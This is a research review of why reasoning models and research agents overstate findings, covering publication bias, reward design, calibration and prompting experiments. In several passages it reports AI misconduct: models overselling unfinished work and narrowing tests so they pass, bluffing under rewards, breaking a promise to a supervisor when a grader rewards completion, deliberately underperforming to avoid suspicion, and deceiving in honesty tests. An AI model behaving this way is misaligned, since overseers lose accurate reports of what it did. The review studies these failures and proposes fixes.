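There is good evidence that published papers leave out many failures. The clearest comparison uses registered reports, which are studies that a journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports suffer less from selective publication, from false positives, or from both. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses, so selective publication may not explain the whole gap.

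*Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons with smaller gaps, 79% against 64% and 66% against 48%. They cover preregistered studies in general, in which researchers record their plan in advance but often have no promise of publication, so some negative results could still have gone unpublished.

Much of the selection for positive results happens before a paper reaches a journal. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Annie Franco and colleagues, who found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments. Lee also cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow. Researchers claimed to beat traditional methods in 93% of the articles, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. A research agent that beats a weak baseline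 and declares success is following a pattern common in at least one part of the literature.

These studies count null results and weak comparisons, not bugs that researchers fixed before writing, so they don't show whether 80 faults in 100 surprises is realistic. They also measure support for a hypothesis, which is often the result the researchers expected. None of them measured how often a finding holds up when a published paper introduces it with "interestingly".

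### Promotional language

The wording of papers has become more promotional too. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) searched 2,394,480 abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 139 promotional adjectives. They had compiled the list from grant applications, where they counted a use of an adjective as promotional if deleting it or replacing it with a neutral word would not change the information.

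Between 1985 and 2020, 133 of the adjectives became more frequent. Together they rose by 5,335 uses per million words, or about one extra promotional adjective per average-length abstract. "Novel" rose most, followed by "important", "key" and "critical". Some of these uses are probably neutral. Millar and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that "significant" is mostly a statistical term in journal abstracts.

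Furuse (2026), in *Expressive Punctuation and Subjective Adjectives in Biomedical Abstracts for Scholarly Communication*, examined words closer to those in reasoning traces. Across 23.6 million biomedical abstracts, "interesting" and "exciting" were rare but had become more common since 1990. Furuse does not report a significant increase for "surprising". The trends are more useful than the rates, because the paper's figures for individual countries are hard to reconcile with its totals. The search matched only whole words, so it missed "interestingly", and it counted technical uses such as "excited electron" along with expressions of excitement.

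Human writers also overclaim, and models may copy them. This explanation is simpler than the one in the laboratory example, where every published surprise was real. Grant applicants, for instance, describe the importance of research they have yet to do. According to *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, the share of successful NIH applications whose abstracts used at least one of 139 promotional adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. A model could learn from such text to announce importance before there is any evidence, even if researchers published all their failures.

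### What mathematicians leave out

Published mathematical proofs normally leave out the attempts that failed. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro to work on problems posed by Paul Erdős, write in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues that models often suggest plausible proof strategies but are "overly confident in the power of existing methods". They don't find this surprising, because mathematicians seldom record why an obvious strategy fails or why a technique can't solve a whole class of problems. They call this missing knowledge the "negative space" of mathematics.

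*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) also treats failed attempts as a part of mathematical practice that affects what mathematicians try next. Experienced mathematicians can learn about these attempts from their own work and from colleagues, but a model that depends on published text has less opportunity to learn about them.

Sawhney and Sellke's remark is an expert observation, and they did not test the plausible cause they suggest for it. The remark also concerns a model's confidence when it proposes a method, whereas a model can mistake a bug for a discovery only after it has a result. Records missing from the training text could contribute to both errors, but evidence for one is only indirect evidence for the other. Trehan and Chopra make a similar distinction. They attribute overconfidence in existing methods to gaps in the training data, but suspect that preference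 training causes overexcitement about results.

### Do models expect too much success?

Lee argues that models inherit the positive bias of the literature and therefore misjudge which research directions will work, but presents no experiment of his own. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put a number on the bias in the literature. The "null result gap" is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true:

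Δ = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true | published)

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that 92% of published hypotheses appear successful and uses a replication project in which about 36% of 100 studies held up. That gives a gap of 0.56, which Chauhan describes as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The formula measures false claims in print and leaves out unpublished work, so it doesn't capture how missing failures could mislead a model. In the laboratory example, the 20 published surprises all appear successful and are all true, so the gap is zero, yet a model that learned from them would still be wrong about 80 of its own 100 surprises.

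If models did absorb an inflated rate of success, they should overrate ideas and hypotheses in general. The evidence on this is mixed. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge research proposals. Among proposals that conference reviewers had given low soundness scores, the models rated 73.87% as sound, and the rate was above 67% for every year from 2022 to 2026. The models seemed to give more weight to familiar benchmarks and baselines than to gaps in how a proposal would test its main claim. They sometimes identified a weakness but gave it too little weight. These results fit the hypothesis, but the models could also be lenient for other reasons, such as training to be agreeable.

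Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found the opposite in biology. They gave models a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell, and up to 16 results from related experiments, then asked for the probability that a direct test had supported the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell better hypotheses from worse ones, but their probabilities were too low on average. Overall, they scored no better than always answering 50%.

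The researchers had balanced the test so that half of the hypotheses were true. In real screens of drugs and genes, most combinations typically show no strong effect, so a model that had learned this would look too pessimistic on a balanced test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat. Even so, models that assumed most hypotheses succeed would have been too optimistic. The models' pessimism therefore counts against a broad version of the hypothesis, in which a literature of mostly positive results makes models optimistic about all research.

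Igoe and colleagues also revealed the results one at a time and recorded how much each changed the stated probability. The models overreacted, as a model would if it raised the odds of a hypothesis tenfold after a result that justified only a threefold increase. This resembles the agent that treats one striking number as a breakthrough. However, the measure combines increases and decreases in probability, so it doesn't show whether the models overreact more to favorable results than to unfavorable ones.

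Another test, *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), cannot show whether models are optimistic. It asked 16 models for the chance that an everyday plan would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail, and it classified 14 of them as optimistic. But its score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so a model scores +15 whether it gives success 70% and failure 45% or the reverse. The score therefore measures a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question mentions.

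### Copying other models' traces

Developers also train many reasoning models on the output of another model, often a larger one. In this process, called distillation, the student model can copy the teacher's style as well as its methods. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared a distilled model with one that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model often wrote "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", while the reinforcement learning model almost never did.

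That is good evidence for copying, but base models can show self-reflection too, so copying is not the only source of self-reflection. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which tracks the word "wait" through one family of open models, cites research by Venhoff and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuning on traces gives a model new mechanisms, whereas reinforcement learning teaches it when to use those it already has. This account fits the frequent self-correction that Nyandwi and colleagues found in a model trained only on example traces. All of these results concern hesitation and self-correction, so it is an inference that models copy "aha" and "this confirms it" in the same way. The inference is reasonable because *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) treats shared vocabulary, tone, and opening and closing phrases as general signs of distillation.

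A developer who tests only accuracy could easily miss announcements that a model has copied from its training traces. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) measured how altering those traces affects accuracy. A model trained on traces with wrong answers was only 3.2% less accurate than one trained on correct traces. Removing reasoning keywords also made little difference, while shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy much more. False announcements in the traces might therefore barely affect accuracy, which would give the developer no reason to remove them. The study did not test whether the trained models repeated unsupported claims.

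Developers often train a student model only on the teacher model's traces that reach a correct answer. This resembles selective publication because the failed attempts disappear. But a successful trace still contains the teacher's wrong turns, which a paper would usually omit, so the student may learn to withdraw claims as well as make them.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) aims to make reasoning traces less useful for training other models, but one of its prompts could also provide material for a direct test of whether training text teaches models to announce discoveries. The prompt tells a model to commit to a wrong method, state a definite wrong answer, retract it and then solve the problem from scratch. Researchers could train one student model on the resulting traces and another on ordinary traces for the same problems, then count each student's unsupported announcements. A third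 student, trained on the first set of traces with the retractions removed, would show whether training on retractions makes a model more careful.

### Training with and without records of failure

To isolate the effect of leaving failures out of training text, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model. One would train on published papers, and the other on the same amount of text with some papers replaced by records of failed attempts, including surprises that turned out to be bugs. Both copies would then receive identical further training and run the same experiments, some with planted bugs and some with real effects of similar size.

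If the hypothesis is right, the copy that learned from failures should announce fewer discoveries when there is a bug and about as many when the effect is real. If its announcements fell equally in both cases, it would only have learned to sound more reserved.

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that had run this experiment. The closest, *ICPRL* (2026), trained models to solve interactive physics tasks. One group of models learned from successful runs that often included five to ten attempts before the solution, and another learned from an equal number of runs that succeeded at the first attempt. The models trained on immediate successes started well, but the other group improved more from one attempt to the next and solved more tasks by the tenth. Records of failure seem to help a model recover from its own failures, but the two sets of runs also came from different sources.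 The study measured success at the tasks, not what the models claimed about their progress.

Lee cites a similar result from chemistry, where Toniato and colleagues found that including failed reactions in the training data improved a model's predictions. Lee also proposes two experiments on completed clinical trials. In the first, models would estimate each trial's chance of success from the information available at the start. Overestimates would not show that publication bias was the cause, and the training data might already include some of the trials' outcomes. The second would add records of failed trials, successful trials or both to the prompt. This would test whether such records help a trained model, not whether their absence from the training data caused the overestimates.

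Comparing medical fields, as Lee suggests, would test the cause more directly. If models overestimate success most in fields where published results are most skewed, selective publication becomes a more likely explanation, although those fields could differ in other ways.

The two-copy experiment would also need a large collection of failures that people had diagnosed. Trehan and Chopra propose gathering working records from experts' research sessions with models. Research agents' logs are another possible source, but they contain the agents' own false announcements. Someone would have to establish which surprises were bugs before training on the logs, or the second copy could learn the habit the experiment is meant to remove.

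## Do the rewards used in training encourage overconfidence?

A habit that a model learns from text lasts only if later training leaves it alone or strengthens it. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt. The score can come from an answer key, a program that runs tests, or a person or model that judges the work. An answer key covers only the final answer. A judge may read more, but a confident description can mislead the judge.

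### What an outcome reward ignores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to answer whether n² + n + 41 is always prime, and four are right. If the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.5. Group Relative Policy Optimization then weights every sentence in a right attempt by +0.5, the difference between its reward and the average, and every sentence in a wrong attempt by −0.5. If the model writes "Aha, the key is that this is always prime" in a right attempt and later withdraws it, training reinforces the false sentence along with the rest.

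The same sentence can also occur in wrong attempts, where training discourages it. If it occurs in two right attempts and two wrong ones, the pushes cancel. If it occurs in three right attempts and one wrong one, they add up to +1. This could happen because the attempts with excited wording also happened to test more cases. An outcome reward therefore discourages false announcements that lead to wrong answers and has no consistent effect on those that the model withdraws or never uses. This better explains why false announcements could survive training than where they come from.

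An outcome reward encourages guessing at the final answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model has good reason to trust, and that a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer. So even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making, and the model gains no reward by adding that it is a guess.

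### When a false success passes the grader

A research report usually has no answer key, so a fallible grader has to judge it. In a hypothetical example, an agent's experiment has failed, and the grader would accept a false report of success 30% of the time. The false report gets a reward of 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected, for an average of 0.3. An honest report of failure always gets 0, so training favors the false report.

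Even with a stricter grader that accepted only 1% of false reports, they would earn a higher average reward than honest reports of failure, though the gap would be smaller. To reverse this, the developer has to change the rewards. If the grader accepts 30% of false reports, the developer could reward an honest report of failure with more than 0.3, or penalize each false report that the grader catches by more than 0.43, because 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.43 is about zero.

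*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a case in which a judge model scored responses against a rubric, or list of criteria. As training went on, one model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they left out the derivation or explanation the task required. The judge could still give these responses high scores. To measure how much the claims affected the scores, the researchers had a judge regrade the responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as satisfied.

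This is unusually direct evidence because unsupported claims of success became more common during training. However, the claims were in the model's responses, and the study doesn't show whether false announcements also increased in reasoning traces. The researchers found the claims by matching keywords and phrases, which can miss claims worded differently.

### How much honesty has to pay

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward of this kind teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model labels a short Python program "correct" or "buggy". If it chooses "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward of r if a checker confirms the failure. If it chooses "correct", it receives a reward of b without any check.

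Calling a buggy program "correct" is a bluff that always earns a reward of b. An honest attempt earns r if the checker accepts it, so its average reward is pr, where p is the share of the model's attempts that the checker accepts. Honesty should therefore earn more on average when pr/b is greater than 1. For one code model, p was 0.735. If r is 1, honesty earns more when b is 0.5 (a ratio of 1.47), but bluffing earns more when b is 0.8 (a ratio of 0.92).

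Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if, by the end, the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the relevant cases. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Below 1, models usually ended up bluffing, although some avoided this by improving at the honest task fast enough that it earned more reward than bluffing. In one of the logic tasks, a probe could still read the truth from a collapsed model's activations, so the model had not simply lost the ability to tell what was true.

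Setting the reward for the honest verdict too high caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

Bottman and Oblomkov used small models and deliberately rewarded a verdict that they could have checked. Their experiment shows that such rewards can teach models to bluff, but it doesn't show how common they are in commercial training.

### Apparent success in commercial models

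Evidence about commercial models is less direct. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that, in his experience with difficult tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold unfinished work, played down problems, and almost never said they might have done a job badly. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to how hard-to-check work is graded in training.

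In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, so that the program could do other work while waiting for a slow operation. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

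Greenblatt found that models typically gave such answers immediately when he asked directly. Inability alone can't easily explain this, although a direct question may also prompt a check that the model hadn't made before. He also noticed that the models avoided testing whole programs and preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass. He guesses that failed tests had been associated with low rewards in training.

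The problems were worst on large tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check, as the grading explanation predicts. But models also make more mistakes on hard tasks, and people have more trouble noticing them. Greenblatt acknowledges that he often can't tell whether a bad incentive or a lack of ability caused a problem, and that he uses the models in unusually demanding ways. He gives no systematic counts. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also saw more cheating on its hardest agent tasks.

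### Sensitivity to what a grader rewards

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to graders. They used checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

The researchers trained two copies of every checkpoint, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second set swaps these preferences. Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

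| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards completion" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly sided with the grader in both versions, even when that meant being honest against the leadership's stated wishes. Without any documents, it had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate, as if it already expected completion to be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences about coding style in 14 evaluations. The checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on, while their responses to differences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

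This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes a grader wants. But the evidence comes from one training run, and OpenAI's released models also receive safety training. Breaking a promise is different from announcing a false result, too.

Training can teach a model to overclaim by reinforcing reports that sound successful, even if the model has no beliefs about graders. Greenblatt suspects that much of the behavior he saw comes from a mixture of such habits. A model that does reason about graders may instead understate its result. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card describing a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct labels and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

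### Preference training

Preference training, which developers used before there were reasoning models, relies on fallible judges. People or models choose the better of two responses, and the language model learns to write more like the chosen ones. If judges can't check a claim and prefer the more assured wording, the model will learn to sound assured. Trehan and Chopra suspect that preference training causes the overexcitement they observed, and this may be how it does so.

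Earlier research shows that training with rewards can damage calibration, but much of it measured token probabilities. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier findings that these probabilities can be well calibrated after a model's initial training on text and become poorly calibrated after preference training. Damani and colleagues cite two studies, from 2019 and 2025, in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. The 2019 study was about machine translation, so the problem isn't specific to chatbots.

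Poorly calibrated token probabilities don't necessarily mean overconfident wording. Damani and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues, which found that preference-trained models stated percentages that were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### How well calibrated is stated confidence?

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how well calibrated reasoning models are. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues found them better calibrated than non-reasoning models. Mei and colleagues found them overconfident, and more so when they reasoned for longer.

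Both papers use expected calibration error. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the gap at that level is 0.30. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each level, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same models, all with 32 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions and hard multiple-choice questions, then chose one of ten confidence levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

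On one set of trivia questions, an ordinary Qwen model had a calibration error of 0.129, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had an error of 0.042. Their accuracy was almost the same, so the second model wasn't better calibrated merely because it knew more. The ordinary model gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% for more than 80% of its answers.

The count of 33 may be wrong, because the paper's main tables give identical results on every dataset for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. One set is probably a copy of the other, which would leave up to six of the favorable comparisons in doubt.

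Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a Gemini reasoning model, but no non-reasoning models for comparison. On the harder question sets, the models typically stated confidence above 85%, often even when their answers were wrong. They looked well calibrated on easier sets, but a model that always claims near-certainty will look well calibrated on any questions it nearly always gets right.

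The main results are compatible, because a model can be less overconfident than its ordinary version and still be overconfident. The Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rarely gave a confidence below 55%. On a harder set of factual questions, it got about half right and had a calibration error of 0.195.

The papers also differ on longer reasoning. Yoon and colleagues interrupted traces at regular intervals and found that reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as the trace went on. They attribute the improvement to considering alternatives and backtracking. When they removed those parts from one model's traces, its calibration error on the trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Making the model continue by adding "Wait" didn't reliably help.

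Mei and colleagues instead varied the effort setting of two models. They write in their abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but in their results more effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average. Calibration got worse mainly where extra reasoning produced few additional right answers. On questions that the models got wrong at every setting, going from low to high effort raised o3-mini's calibration error by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2. More reasoning therefore seems to help when it leads a model to reconsider, but to make the model more confident when it only elaborates the same mistake.

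Later results are also mixed. Gani and colleagues found that a reasoning model's wording was less decisive than an ordinary model's, but Nyandwi and colleagues found reasoning models no better at matching confidence to reasoning.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested also differed from the ordinary models in their training examples and the length of their traces. To measure the reward's effect, researchers need to train the same model on the same questions and change only the reward.

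### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues ran such an experiment. Their model gives an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward starts from the usual 1 or 0 for correctness and subtracts a Brier penalty, the squared distance between q and the outcome:

Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 0.4 chance of being right. If the model claims certainty (q = 1), the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong:

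0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

If the model says 40%, the penalty is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 when the answer is right and 0.4² = 0.16 when it is wrong:

0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

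With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. The correctness term removes this incentive by rewarding correct answers. If the model honestly states its probability p of being correct, its average total reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The 40% answer therefore averages 0.16, compared with 0 for the deliberate error and −0.2 for the same answer stated with certainty.

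A logarithmic penalty also favors honest confidence, but it would not work here. The honest 40% answer would earn about −0.27, so the deliberate error would again be the better choice.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with too little information. They repeated the experiment on mathematics problems. "Other tasks" in the table are question sets the model didn't train on.

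| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model for HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (base model for mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
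| Mathematics, outcome reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The Brier penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy on the trained tasks. Calibration errors on other tasks are still large. Damani and colleagues note that even the improved models sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

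The paper's abstract says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but the table supports this only for tasks the model wasn't trained on. On the trained tasks, the calibration error fell because the model got more answers right, but its confidence became no more informative. A model that claimed 100% every time and was right 63.0% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37, which is what the HotpotQA model scored. The same calculation gives its score of 0.46 on other tasks. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

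The outcome-trained model appears to be worse calibrated than the reasoning models in the study by Yoon and colleagues, and its shorter reasoning may explain part of the difference. It wrote an average of 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, which left little room to consider alternatives. Asking it to analyze its uncertainty made its responses longer but reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward.

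Other researchers have proposed a simpler scheme that gives a fixed reward for "I don't know". Bottman and Oblomkov tested one on school mathematics with a small model that got 70.1% of its answers right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the model averages about 0.70 by answering, so it would score higher by always saying "I don't know" if the reward for that were above 0.70. In runs where that reward was too high, the model ended up answering at most 20% of new problems. The Brier penalty avoids this threshold because the model can still answer and state a low confidence.

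### From final answers to announcements

*Beyond Binary Rewards* provides strong evidence about confidence in a final answer, but much weaker evidence about announcements made during reasoning. The model states its confidence after it has finished reasoning, and the penalty depends only on that number. A false "This confirms it" increases the penalty if it leaves the model too sure at the end, but not if the model withdraws the claim or never uses it. An outcome reward also doesn't penalize false claims that have no effect on the final answer.

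The wording of a reasoning trace can affect the model's final confidence. Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from one model's traces and had the model state its confidence again. Accuracy on the trivia questions hardly changed, but the model became overconfident and its calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.109. False announcements of success might also raise confidence, but the experiment only removed expressions of doubt. Inserting "this confirms it" into otherwise unchanged traces would test the idea directly.

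A developer could also apply the Brier penalty to each announcement. The penalty for the false claim "This is always prime" would be 1 if the model claimed certainty and 0.36 if it gave the claim a 60% chance. But someone would first have to turn every announcement into a checkable claim and find out whether it was true. "Interesting" contains no definite claim to check, and a model could avoid the penalty by announcing nothing, even insights that would help a reader. In open research, where nobody yet knows which claims are true, the developer would again have to rely on a fallible judge, and a persuasive false announcement could earn a reward just as a false report does.

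## Which prompts reduce overstatement?

Researchers have tested telling a model to reconsider its answer, asking it to be accurate or honest, and stopping it from writing words such as "wait". Many of these tests measured whether the final answer was right, which is different from whether the model overstated it.

### Telling a model to reconsider

When a model changed its approach by itself, its answer was usually less likely to be right. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, the researchers also tried prompting this change. After the model had answered each problem normally, they queried it again with the same settings and added the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

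The table shows the results for mathematics. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures, as shares of the answers that were wrong or right at the first attempt.

| Model | Pairs of attempts | Accuracy, first attempt | Accuracy, second attempt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 320,000 | 32.2% | 40.6% | 50,574 (23%) | 23,500 (23%) |
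| Qwen2.5-7B | 14,176 | 55.1% | 61.1% | 2,156 (34%) | 1,309 (17%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 222,658 | 44.2% | 40.0% | 27,106 (22%) | 36,439 (37%) |

The smallest model gained 8.4 percentage points because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones, although it was no more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Qwen2.5-7B was more selective. Llama 3.1-8B spoiled so many right answers that its accuracy fell, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the method "yields consistent gains". On crosswords the smallest model gained only half a point, and it still solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles.

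D'Aliberti and Ribeiro do not report a second attempt without the cue, so the effect of the wording is uncertain. Luck can't explain the whole gain, because a model that answers again under the same conditions should do as well on average as before. But if the second query included the first attempt, the model could build on its earlier work and had another 750 tokens to finish it. Either could improve the answer even if the prompt did not suggest an error.

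The missing control matters even more for the finding that the cue helps most when the model is unsure. In a larger set of 464,000 pairs from the smallest model, accuracy rose by 15.4 points when the first attempt was among the most uncertain fifth, and by 5.8 points otherwise. Some of that difference would probably appear without the cue, because an unusually uncertain attempt is often unusually bad, and a fresh attempt at the same problem will tend to be closer to the model's usual performance. Among attempts at the same problem, uncertainty in the first attempt did not reliably predict success in the second (p = 0.15), although a much smaller test with three other cues found a strong link.

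These results don't measure overstatement, because a model can replace a wrong answer with a right one and sound equally sure of both. The cue implies that something is wrong even when the first answer is right, which may be why the models changed so many right answers to wrong ones. The other three cues also suggested an error, so the experiment doesn't show what a neutral request to check would do.

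### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured something closer to overclaiming. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the originals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

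- made a general claim about a whole group, such as "parental warmth is protective", without saying how many or which people it applied to
- stated a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

In one case, a trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people. The trial's conclusion did not include that general claim about safety.

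The researchers compared three prompts. The first only asked for a summary. The second included "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and the third told the model "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows how often, out of 100 medical abstracts, four models drew a broad conclusion when the abstract had none.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
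|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Overall, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Odds ratios overstate the change in probability when an outcome is common, so Peters and Chin-Yee's description of broad conclusions as about twice as likely may be too strong. If half of the summaries were broad with the simple prompt, about 66% would be broad with the accuracy prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with broad summaries falling from 14 to 8 when asked for accuracy, though this could be due to chance.

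It is unclear why the request backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The prompt may also have produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to include a broad conclusion, and one was enough for a summary to count as overgeneralized.

The measure is strict because it counts a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broader conclusion, even if the evidence justifies it. But the normal style of summaries doesn't fully explain the results, because models' summaries of 100 medical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as human experts' summaries of the same articles.

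Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers make models summarize results in the past tense. This instruction is more specific than asking for accuracy, but they did not include it in the three prompts they tested. They also recommend lowering the temperature. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and a literature search found no replication on newer ones. *SciZoom* (2026) reports a related check, in which two annotators reviewed 223 model-written statements about what research papers had contributed and judged 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. The study did not test different prompts or measure whether the statements were broader than what the papers said, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding.

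### Asking for honesty

*Trilemma* (2026) tested an explicit instruction to be honest in situations where honesty, confidentiality and completing the task conflicted. The researchers ran 100 agents, based on five models, with a paragraph about honesty in the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before its task). They compared the results with those of the same models without the paragraph.

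| Outcome | Without the honesty paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Made a false claim | 30 | 28 |
| Misled without a false claim | 34 | 38 |
| Did not deceive | 23 | 26 |

These differences are within noise. The reasoning traces changed more. Without the paragraph, 21 of the 30 agents that made a false claim acknowledged in the trace that it was false. With the paragraph, 12 of 28 did. The numbers are small, but if the effect is real, the paragraph made false claims harder to detect from the trace without making them less common.

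A model may acknowledge a problem and then dismiss it. In the main experiment of *Trilemma*, 18 of the 20 agents that had acknowledged a false claim argued against their own doubt before sending the claim. Of those, 12 ended up treating it as true. These agents had a reason to hide something, though, and a research agent writing up an experiment usually doesn't. An honesty instruction might work better when no other instruction conflicts with it.

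Nyandwi and colleagues ran the closest test on ordinary reasoning, and they also found that a prompt asking for well-matched confidence made little difference to how often the model's confidence was well matched.

### Banning the words

Another approach is to stop a model from using reflective language. A program can set the probability of an unwanted word to almost zero, so the model has to continue with a different one.

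In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) kept models from generating "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "maybe", "check" and similar words. In three large models trained by reinforcement learning, mathematics traces became 13–31% shorter. Changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of two or three points to a rise of six. The smaller changes mean little because one of the tests has only 30 problems, so a gain of 1.3 points over five runs is two more right answers out of 150.

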